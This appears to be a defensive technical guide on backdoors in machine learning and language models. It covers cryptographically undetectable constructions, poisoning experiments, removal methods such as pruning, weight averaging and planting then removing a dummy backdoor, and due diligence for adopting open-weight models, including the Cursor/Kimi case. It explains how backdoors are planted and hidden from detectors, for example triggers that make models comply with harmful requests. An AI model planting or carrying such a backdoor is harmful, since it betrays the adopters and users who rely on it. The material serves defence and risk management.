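Some backdoors provably evade every practical detector, including those not yet invented. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

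The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T flags an honestly trained model] − Pr[T flags a backdoored model]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length grows. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible key. In the terms used above, the detection rate equals the false positive rate, so a clean result doesn't change the estimate at all.

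The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box setting, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier that is undetectable in this setting. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which overrides the output whenever part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

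The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, since the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

In the white-box setting, the tester also has the weights and the training data, as an adopter of an open-weight model at least partly does. Here the proofs cover much less. The main one applies to random Fourier features, an older method that computes

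sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is random and stays fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that it looks random but gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the model's answer flips.

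To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's vectors from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a proof that this is as hard as certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of simple network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a cluster hidden in a random network of connections.

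Recent progress by AI has not broken the lattice assumption. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. This proof uses unstructured lattices, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic reported no better attack on those.

The white-box backdoor is also easy to build. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes one made with two standard Python libraries. Statistical tests found no difference between the clean and backdoored models. The paper doesn't reproduce the proof of hardness, so the experiment shows only that those tests fail to detect the backdoor.

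It is less clear that this backdoor is useful to the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key. Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it can also recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

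### Extensions to larger models

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in deep networks. Its owner can use a key to take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output, which might, for example, make a system treat two different images as a match. No test can reliably detect the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. But the proof holds only if the first layer is made of random numbers, compresses the input, and never changes in training. The later layers must also neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

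In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered pretrained image classifiers, which are closer to models in everyday use. They hid a faint signal in the last layers' weights and covered it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all their tests, three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. However, the proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had the same kind of noise added. An adopter with the original weights could see that someone had changed them, but not whether the change hides a backdoor.

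Only one of these extensions, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), covers language models. It assumes that developers scramble every model before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that hides how a program works without changing what it does. The method is far too slow for real use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. An adopter could also refuse a model that arrived in this form.

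### What carries over to large language models

No white-box proof covers the language models that adopters download. Their developers train all the layers, leaving no fixed random layer to hide a key in. The trigger in random Fourier features is also a small change to numerical inputs, but a prompt is made of tokens, which can't change slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

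The black-box argument carries over more easily to language models, because a prompt can contain a signature as a string of characters. A developer could build the checker into the model by setting some of its weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites earlier work that put cryptographic components into the weights of a transformer, the design behind current language models, so that even someone with the weights couldn't find the trigger. A trigger search that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that such a backdoor is absent. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the added components.

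Fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily damage a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, making it only slightly larger, so that no amount of gradient descent changes it. If an attacker did this to the whole model, fine-tuning would have no effect, which would reveal the attack, but the attacker might protect only the backdoor's signature checker.

Kaneko shows that an attacker can't get the same protection by poisoning the training data. If labelled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the same number can teach a defender's model to recognise it, and a trigger too complex to learn can't be planted by poisoning.

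Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high number at one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models scored 85% to 93%. In the other, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, as in lattice cryptography. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists both sides' models did no better than guessing.

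This rules out the worst case for poisoned web text, but it doesn't make a clean scan more reassuring, because the defender in the proof already has thousands of examples labelled as triggered or not, and a screener usually has none. In a further test, Kaneko used an existing search method to collect examples from the backdoored model, with the planted reply known in advance. The method worked when the trigger was one string or a few that had to appear together. When the trigger required ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

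No existing test of a language model's weights reliably finds backdoors, although nobody has proved that an ordinary language model can hide one from every such test. In practice, the main limit on a clean result is that the available detectors recognise only a few kinds of backdoor.

### Defences that don't depend on detection

An adopter who can't tell whether a model is backdoored might still be able to detect the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and alters the function to change its output on that input but almost nowhere else. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which of the two cases it is.

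With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs. This limit is lower for more flexible types of model. With realistic computing power, the defender can win if the type of model is simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Their rules also help the defender by giving the attacker a random trigger, whereas a real attacker can choose one.

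The adopter can also change how they use the model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This can cancel a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input, if the adopter knows roughly how large those changes are. But an attacker who knows how much noise the adopter adds can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

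*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by never running the model on the input the attacker prepared for. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and uses the program to compute 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. It returns 87 and 85, which the user then has it add to get 72. Each of the three inputs looks random, so if the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if someone rigged the program to get 27 + 45 wrong.

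The method works because addition lets the user split a question into random questions and recombine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a rule such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown how to do this for a request to summarise a case file or write a login page.

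## Removing a backdoor nobody has found

An adopter who has screened a model and found no backdoor can still alter it, without knowing the trigger, in ways that tend to damage backdoors. In laboratory tests, the best of these methods cut attack success rates from over 80% to a few percent, but mostly when the hidden backdoor resembled one the adopter could plant themselves.

Most models that pass screening are probably clean, so an adopter should care most about what a treatment does to a clean model. Researchers usually report how much accuracy a backdoored model loses instead. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight treatments on backdoored image classifiers and on near-identical copies trained without a working backdoor. Seven of the treatments lowered the clean copies' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the copies. Some treatments had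 seemed to improve backdoored models in one popular benchmark, because the benchmark's settings never lowered the learning rate for those models and almost any further training helped.

### Pruning quiet units

Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, assumes that some units in a network respond only to the trigger. The adopter runs clean data through the model and averages each unit's activation. If four units average 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.02, the adopter deletes the last one, which is nearly inactive on clean data. They then retrain the model on clean data to repair the damage.

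The amount of retraining data largely determines how much accuracy the model loses. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning lowered a clean image classifier's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Zhao and colleagues tried fine-pruning on BERT models with a backdoor similar to NeuBA. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points across nine tasks, but the attack still succeeded between 6% and 99% of the time, depending on the task.

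Pruning is harder in models that write text. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a backdoor in such a model affects a whole sequence of tokens instead of one label, so identifying the responsible units is harder and takes more computation. Those units may also be active on ordinary text. The language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models use many of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German, so pruning could miss those heads or damage the model's French. Pruning can also activate a dormant backdoor, and the retraining that follows can revive a suppressed one, as it did in Jin and colleagues' image model.

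### Retraining on clean data

An adopter can also train for longer or on more varied data. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other treatments on three models that labelled the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph).

| Treatment | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
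| None | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Retraining on clean data | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| Attention distillation | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| Averaging with clean weights, then retraining | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Planting known backdoors, then removing them | 6% | 3% | 4% |

None of the treatments reduced average accuracy on ordinary reviews by more than about one point. Retraining slightly improved accuracy but left two of the three models almost as dangerous as before.

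Broader data can help, as it did with Zhan and colleagues' coding agent, but it can also weaken the model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of several backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. The backdoors stayed active. After this and the earlier training that planted the backdoors, two Qwen models scored about five and six points lower than the originals on a general-knowledge test, while one of the Gaperon models gained about six points. The new text was probably worse than Qwen's original training data and better than Gaperon's, which would explain the difference. People who adopt a strong base model rarely have better text than its developer used.

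### Averaging weights with a clean model

Suppose the suspect's weights equal a clean model's weights θ plus a change Δ. Mixing the two in proportions α and 1 − α gives

α(θ + Δ) + (1 − α)θ = θ + αΔ

With α = 0.3, the mixture keeps 30% of every change, whether the change supports the backdoor or a useful skill. Further training on clean data can then rebuild the skill, but that data contains no examples that would rebuild the backdoor. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Fine-Mixing, a 2022 method that works this way. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it did much better on average than retraining alone, but it failed in some cases. For example, the paragraph trigger still worked 52.5% of the time on the Llama model.

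*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) objects that averaging needs a verified clean model with a compatible architecture and doesn't guarantee complete removal. Even the same architecture isn't enough if the two models were trained independently. One model's first unit might detect French and its second anger, while the other model has them in the opposite order, so averaging would produce two units that each respond partly to French and partly to anger. The only suitable partners for a new base model are therefore the same developer's other releases, which may share the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) trains its own clean partner on a small dataset, but it still needs a clean model to start from.

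An adopter who has the clean original could just use it. Averaging makes sense mainly when a stranger's altered version has a skill that the original lacks, such as writing good Galician.

### Training a fresh model on the suspect's answers

A more drastic option is to collect the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts and train a different model on them. If no prompt contains the trigger, the planted behaviour doesn't appear in the answers, so the new model has no direct examples to learn it from. The attention distillation in Lin and colleagues' table doesn't test this, because it retrains the suspect model itself.

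A trigger that occurs naturally in the prompts could still get through. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the company name that sets off a backdoor, 100,000 prompts would yield about ten bad answers. Ten is probably too few to plant the backdoor again, since Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but their experiment was very different. Behaviour that needs no secret trigger is more likely to carry over, as the insecure code from DeepSeek's distilled Llama model suggests. The adopter also needs a second base model to train, and has to trust that one instead.

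### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can weaken others. They worked with six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and the eight behaviours fell into four classes:

- switching to French or to German;
- describing something positive or something negative;
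- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

The researchers planted all eight backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models, using roughly 500 examples of each. The Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers planted only the other six. They then removed one backdoor at a time from each model. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on about 200 ordinary texts with the trigger inserted and the original continuation unchanged, so that it learned to ignore the trigger. Finally, they tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

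In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both. Removing one backdoor can therefore affect another that entered during pretraining, the case that most worries adopters of a new base model.

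The fixed sentences were the main exception. In the larger Llama model, their average success rate was near 100% even after the other classes were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a sturdier mechanism than a general behaviour does. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed replies, so scanning and removal may partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations of every component in the model when a given trigger was present. They compared two removals, i and j, by computing

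Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

where dᵢ(c) is the average shift of component c in removal i. For example, suppose a model has three components. Removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the German one shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and removing "Bob" shifts them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The German removal is at a distance of 0.2 from the French one, and the "Bob" removal is at a distance of 1.0. The French backdoor should therefore suffer more from the German removal. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this distance and the success rate that remained was between about 0.7 and 0.95. The success rate typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

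This suggests a way to remove unknown backdoors. The adopter plants a second backdoor, then trains the model to ignore its trigger, hoping that this also removes any hidden backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tested this on models with a hidden backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. The planted backdoor had the same effect but a different trigger, and it took 200 examples to plant and another 200 to remove. The table gives the hidden backdoor's success rate in Llama 3.1 8B.

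| Hidden trigger | No treatment | Retraining on refusals | Planting and removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The Llama model's answers stayed about as helpful as before, but the Mistral model's average score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Each result comes from a single run with 99 test prompts.

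The adopter has to guess what the attacker's backdoor is meant to do. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected the hidden one that produced harmful answers. Lin and colleagues' version worked with a planted phrase that differed from the attacker's, but both backdoors added a fixed phrase in the same sentiment task. An adopter could plant and then remove several backdoors with different aims, such as writing insecure code, leaking files and giving biased answers. Iwahana and colleagues expect this to require more resources and think it may reduce the model's general quality.

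The similarity between triggers may also explain part of the success. Bouger and colleagues' triggers were all odd three-word sequences, so the models may have learned to ignore any such sequence. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. An attacker who knows about the method could also try to build a backdoor that shifts the model's activations in an unusual way, but neither team tested this.

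### Training against triggers recovered by search

Patronus, Zhao and colleagues' system, targets NeuBA and similar attacks, which tie each trigger to a fixed representation. The search starts with several random words and replaces them one at a time. To choose a replacement for word t, it looks for the word w that minimises

(e_w − e_t) · ∇L

where e_w and e_t are the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. L is low when texts containing the same candidate have similar representations, and texts with different candidates or none have different ones. The dot product estimates how much the swap would change L. A candidate counts as a trigger if adding it to a text leaves a cosine similarity below 0.4 with the original text, while different texts containing it have a similarity above 0.9.

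Patronus found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones. In the most thorough search, which took between 24 minutes and just over an hour per model, it found about 99% to 100% of the single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers. About half of the words it flagged were not triggers the attacker had planted.

The adopter can block the recovered triggers in the product's input, and can also retrain the model in one of two ways. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the triggers to the adopter's task data and keeps the correct labels. Adversarial pretraining trains the model to represent a text with a trigger as it would the same text without one. On film reviews, adversarial fine-tuning reduced one attack's success rate from 99.6% to 10%, and adversarial pretraining reduced it to 9%, with little change in accuracy. The rate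 for a clean model was 8%. Adversarial pretraining did less well on offensive-language detection, where 46% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 31% on a clean model.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the adopter doesn't need to recover every trigger, because retraining on most of them also disables the rest. As evidence, they report that retraining still brought attack success down to about the clean level when an attacker disguised the triggers and the search recovered fewer of them. But these results are for text classification, and the largest model they mention testing had 1.3 billion parameters. The search also depends on the backdoor producing a fixed representation, which a backdoor in a chat or coding model doesn't have to do.

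### Checking whether the treatment worked

The adopter can't measure the success rate of a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Good behaviour after treatment proves little, since the model also behaved well before treatment. The adopter can't compute Bouger and colleagues' distance either, because it requires text that contains the trigger.

The adopter can instead test the treatment on a copy of the model, after planting several backdoors in it with different aims and kinds of trigger. If the treatment itself involves planting and removing a backdoor, the test backdoors must differ from that one. If many of the test backdoors survive, the treatment is too weak. If all of them disappear, it works at least on backdoors planted by light fine-tuning, though one from pretraining may be harder to remove. The adopter then discards the copy and treats the original model.

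The adopter should also put the copy through its usual fine-tuning before the final test, because a suppressed backdoor can return. This step checks, too, whether the treatment suits the stage at which the attack happened. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) rarely stopped attacks made at another.

Training can also make a trigger narrower without removing the backdoor, as adversarial training did in some of the *Sleeper Agents* models. A model trained to ignore "copper lantern six" might still respond to "copper lantern seven". The risk is greatest when the adopter trains on approximate triggers found by a search, although in Patronus's own tests the attacker's real triggers also stopped working.

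Patronus also provides evidence that a model can answer correctly while part of a backdoor remains. After adversarial fine-tuning, the model gave the right labels, but its representations of texts with and without triggers still formed separate groups. Because the model could still distinguish triggered texts, later training might link the trigger to bad behaviour again. After adversarial pretraining the groups merged, which is a better sign of removal. An adopter can make this comparison only for triggers they have found or planted.

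A narrower trigger is also harder to find, because Microsoft's scanner often succeeds with only part of a trigger. The adopter should therefore finish screening the model before trying to remove a backdoor, and keep an unmodified copy for later tests.

### Treating the model or choosing another

Computing power is a small part of the cost of removing a possible backdoor from a moderately sized model. Bouger and colleagues used about 290 million tokens to plant and remove backdoors. Training on that many tokens would take one H100 graphics card roughly ten hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, and more than a thousand hours for one with a trillion if every parameter is active. These figures use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Most of the expense is likely to come from staff time, repeated testing and any lasting loss of quality.

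Suppose an adopter thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, and that a treatment would remove half of all backdoors. The treatment would lower the chance to 1 in 2,000. That is worth doing if the model performs as well as before, but hardly worth a guaranteed loss of five points on general knowledge tests. An adopter that a capable government might target could reasonably start with a higher estimate and accept a larger loss.

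Switching to another model is easiest before the adopter has built anything. Later it can take months, by DoorDash's estimate. A replacement from another reputable developer can't be proved clean either, so switching helps only if the adopter has a reason to trust the new supplier more. The adopter usually has such a reason when the current model is a stranger's altered copy of a well-known one, and going back to the original release is then easier and more dependable than any treatment. Downloading a copy that someone else has treated, such as Hirundo's altered Qwen model, means trusting one more party with the weights.

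## Due diligence and model risk management before adoption

An adopter who can't prove that a base model is clean still has to decide whether to use it, and for what. The eight steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so an adopter should discover an unacceptable licence term before paying for weeks of tests.

| Step | Evidence to keep | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the lineage and get the files from the original publisher | Exact version, download address and date, checksums, and who made each later change | Recording only a family name, such as "Qwen" |
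| 2. Check licence, ownership and legal limits | A saved copy of the licence, the owners' names and a dated check of government lists | Reading the licence of a different version |
| 3. Rate the use by possible harm | A description of the use, the rating and the reasons for it | Approving a model once for every use |
| 4. Gather the developer's disclosures | Published documents, answers and a list of unanswered questions | Treating benchmark scores as evidence of security |
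| 5. Screen before and after fine-tuning | Prompts, outputs, settings, control results and checksums of the tested files | Testing one file and deploying another |
| 6. Approve with conditions | A signed decision with conditions and an expiry date | Setting conditions that no software enforces |
| 7. Monitor | Logs, alerts and repeated test results | Leaving nobody in charge after launch |
| 8. Keep a tested replacement | The date and result of the last trial switch | Choosing a replacement with the same base model |

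### Lineage and the Cursor case

An adopter should start from the original publisher's files wherever possible and do any compression or conversion itself, because altering a published model is cheap. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees' November report says that removing most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model cost about $4,400. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

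The uploader of a model usually fills in the field that names its parent, so the adopter should check the claim, for example by comparing the model's architecture, vocabulary and weights with those of the supposed parent. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a model with unrelated weights probably has a different parent.

A customer who reaches a model only through its supplier's service can't make this comparison. Cursor's customers were in that position on March 19, 2026, when the company launched its coding model Composer 2 without naming the base model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that within hours of the launch a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and found Kimi's name in the model's internal identifier. An executive confirmed the connection the same day. In a letter to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, the House Homeland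 Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) quote co-founder Aman Sanger admitting that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". By then Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers.

Cursor disclosed the base model late but fully. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), published the same month, names Kimi K2.5, as does Rush's post on Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*. But customers can't count on an outsider to discover the base. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. A customer who cares about lineage should get a contract that requires the supplier to name the base model and give notice before changing it. An upgrade doesn't necessarily change the base. Cursor built Composer 2.5, for example, on the same Kimi K2.5 weights.

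Cursor did much more than light fine-tuning. One of its executives said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. That much training might weaken a backdoor, but nobody has published a test of whether backdoors survive further training in a model this large.

According to the technical report's main text, Cursor chose the base for its coding knowledge, its ability to keep track of a program's state, how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it ran. Security isn't among the reasons given there, but Cursor may still have run security checks. In their letter, the committees asked Anysphere for records of any search for backdoors, or its reasons for not searching. They also asked which other models the company had considered and whether anyone had assessed the risks of a Chinese base. An adopter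 should write down its own answers to these questions when it chooses a model, because they are harder to reconstruct later.

The lineage record should include companies that host the model, since they may handle customers' data even if they never change the weights. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced a break-in to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and that Fireworks had exposed. The break-in did not involve any hidden behaviour in Kimi's weights.

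### Licence, ownership and legal limits

Licence terms can change between versions of the same model family. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently. A reader's comment under *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a weak source, quotes the same condition for K2.5.

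Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 mainly affect companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning of it, and that internal use is exempt. A seller needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million in total over any twelve months. That total includes revenue unrelated to K3, so a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement as soon as it offers the model, even if K3 has earned it nothing.

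Other developers vary their licence terms from model to model. Alibaba kept the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen3.8-27B but restricted its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7, then allowed it for M3 with a $20 million revenue threshold. An adopter should therefore save the licence that came with the exact model files it uses.

VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may have initially broken the K2.5 licence by not displaying the model's name. A separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and the partnership with Fireworks may have done so. An adopter that relies on an intermediary's agreement should get the relevant terms in writing.

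The ownership check should cover the developer's investors and any disputes about how it made the model. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot, Alibaba and four other developers of violating American companies' terms of use to train their models. It is unclear whether an American company could win a claim against an adopter, which took no part in the alleged violations. But open licences usually disclaim all warranties, so an adopter that faced a claim probably couldn't recover its costs from the developer.

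Legal limits depend on the adopter's customers as well as on the model. A company with a government contract should check whether it falls under the DeepSeek order or a similar one.

### Rating the use

An adopter should rate the risk of each use separately, because the same weights can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) offers terms that other industries can use. A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. Its exposure is how much the business depends on its output, and its purpose is what that output is for. Exposure and purpose determine the model's materiality, which determines how much scrutiny it gets.

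Inherent risk is high for almost any large base model, so it does little to separate one use from another. For hidden behaviour, four other questions are more useful:

- What is the worst thing the output could cause with the permissions the model will have?
- Who could put a trigger in front of the model, including by accident?
- How soon would someone notice a bad output?
- Could the adopter undo the damage?

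The answer to the first question sets the upper limit on harm. It hardly matters that anyone can send the model a trigger if the model can only mislabel an internal photo archive. If it can move money, the answers to the remaining questions determine how strict the conditions must be, and sometimes whether to use a model at all.

The adopter should also assess the combined risk of everything it builds on the base model. The Federal Reserve recommends looking at aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods. Twenty products fine-tuned from one base model may each seem minor, but a single backdoor in the base could affect all of them.

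### Disclosures and screening

The adopter should ask the developer where the training data came from, who could change the weights before release, whether the model contains a deliberate fingerprint, and how to report a suspected backdoor. Many developers won't reply to a company that pays them nothing. If the developer doesn't reply, the adopter can choose a better-documented model, impose stricter conditions, or go ahead without the answers and record who approved that decision. Better-documented models exist. For example, VentureBeat reports that Nvidia released two of its Nemotron models in March 2026 with their training datasets and reinforcement learning recipes.

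Developers' answers need independent checking. A statement that staff reviewed all the training data is more credible if an outside auditor has seen the reviews. Even a vague answer can help, because it puts the developer on record and gives the adopter something specific to check.

Before screening starts, the adopter should decide which results would stop the project. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a product will be tempted to explain away a strange output. Someone outside that team should run the tests, or at least repeat some of them. The Federal Reserve calls this kind of review "effective challenge". The reviewers need expertise, independence and enough influence in the organisation to get things changed.

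The tests should cover both the downloaded weights and the fine-tuned weights. The adopter should automatically check that the deployed file's checksum matches the tested file's, because someone may compress the model for speed after testing.

### Limits on what the model can do

Ordinary security controls can limit the harm from a backdoor even if nobody knows it exists. Approval should depend on having them in place.

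| Limit | Hidden behaviour it would stop | Hidden behaviour it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| No outbound network access | Sending files or passwords to an outside address, or downloading a malicious script | A false summary, flawed code, or private training data in a reply to a user |
| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions the task needs | Reading or changing anything outside the task | Misusing a permission the task does need |
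| Independent code review | Conspicuous flaws, unexplained commands and unknown software packages | A subtle flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Human approval of consequential actions | A payment or deletion that the approver can see is wrong | A harmful action that looks routine, or one that the model's own summary has made seem sensible |

Network access should be off by default, except to a short list of permitted addresses. This restriction applies only to the machine where it is set, so a command planted in the model's code can still connect to the network once the company runs that code on another machine.

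OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calls the opposite of least privilege "excessive agency". The 2025 edition of its top ten risks for language model applications divides this into too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. An assistant that reads invoices may need access to one folder, but it doesn't need a long-lived password or permission to delete files.

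Code review works better with a list of approved packages, because software can then reject any name not on the list, including one with a single wrong letter that a human reviewer can easily miss. Cursor announced a partnership with the security company Chainguard in April 2026 to steer generated code towards vetted components. Another model with the same base is an unreliable check, since a backdoor that inserts a flaw could also make that model approve the flaw.

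An approver should see the action's details as they appear in the system that will carry it out. For a payment, that means the recipient's account and the amount, because a tampered model could describe a transfer to a stranger as a routine refund. Approval requests also have to be rare enough for people to pay attention to them. Someone who approves 300 actions a day at 30 seconds each spends two and a half hours on them and will probably start approving them without checking.

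### Monitoring and a tested replacement

After launch, the adopter should keep the weights fixed and rerun a set of tests on a schedule. An unexpected change in the results then suggests a change in the surrounding software or a swapped file. The adopter should also investigate blocked attempts to reach the network, since they may be the first visible sign of a planted behaviour.

Logs are also useful when a trigger is discovered later. If a researcher publishes a trigger for the model two years after launch, an adopter who kept the old prompts can search them to find out whether anyone used it. Those prompts may contain private information, so the adopter has to weigh this benefit against the risk of storing them.

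A company should end or at least reopen its approval of a model after a new fine-tune, a new permission, a new group of users, a change in the law or a credible report about the developer. Such reviews can lead a company to abandon a model that works well. According to Constantin, Anysphere told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", though it has set no timetable.

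A replacement model should come from a different developer and have a different lineage. The adopter should fine-tune it on the same data, test it on the same tasks and occasionally send it real work. DoorDash's estimate suggests that without this preparation, a company could be stuck for months with a model it no longer trusts. Staff should also be able to carry out critical tasks for a while without any model.

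### What bank regulators expect

Banks had formal rules for checking models long before language models were common, and many companies outside banking have copied them. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these checks (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). The guidance called for qualified people, independent of the model's developers, to check its design, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with real outcomes. It also called for banks that bought a model to get evidence of how the supplier had built and tested it, and to plan for losing the supplier's support.

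The regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's law firm summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists SR 11-7 among several documents they withdrew. The new version, SR 26-2, keeps most of the principles but applies them more flexibly. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

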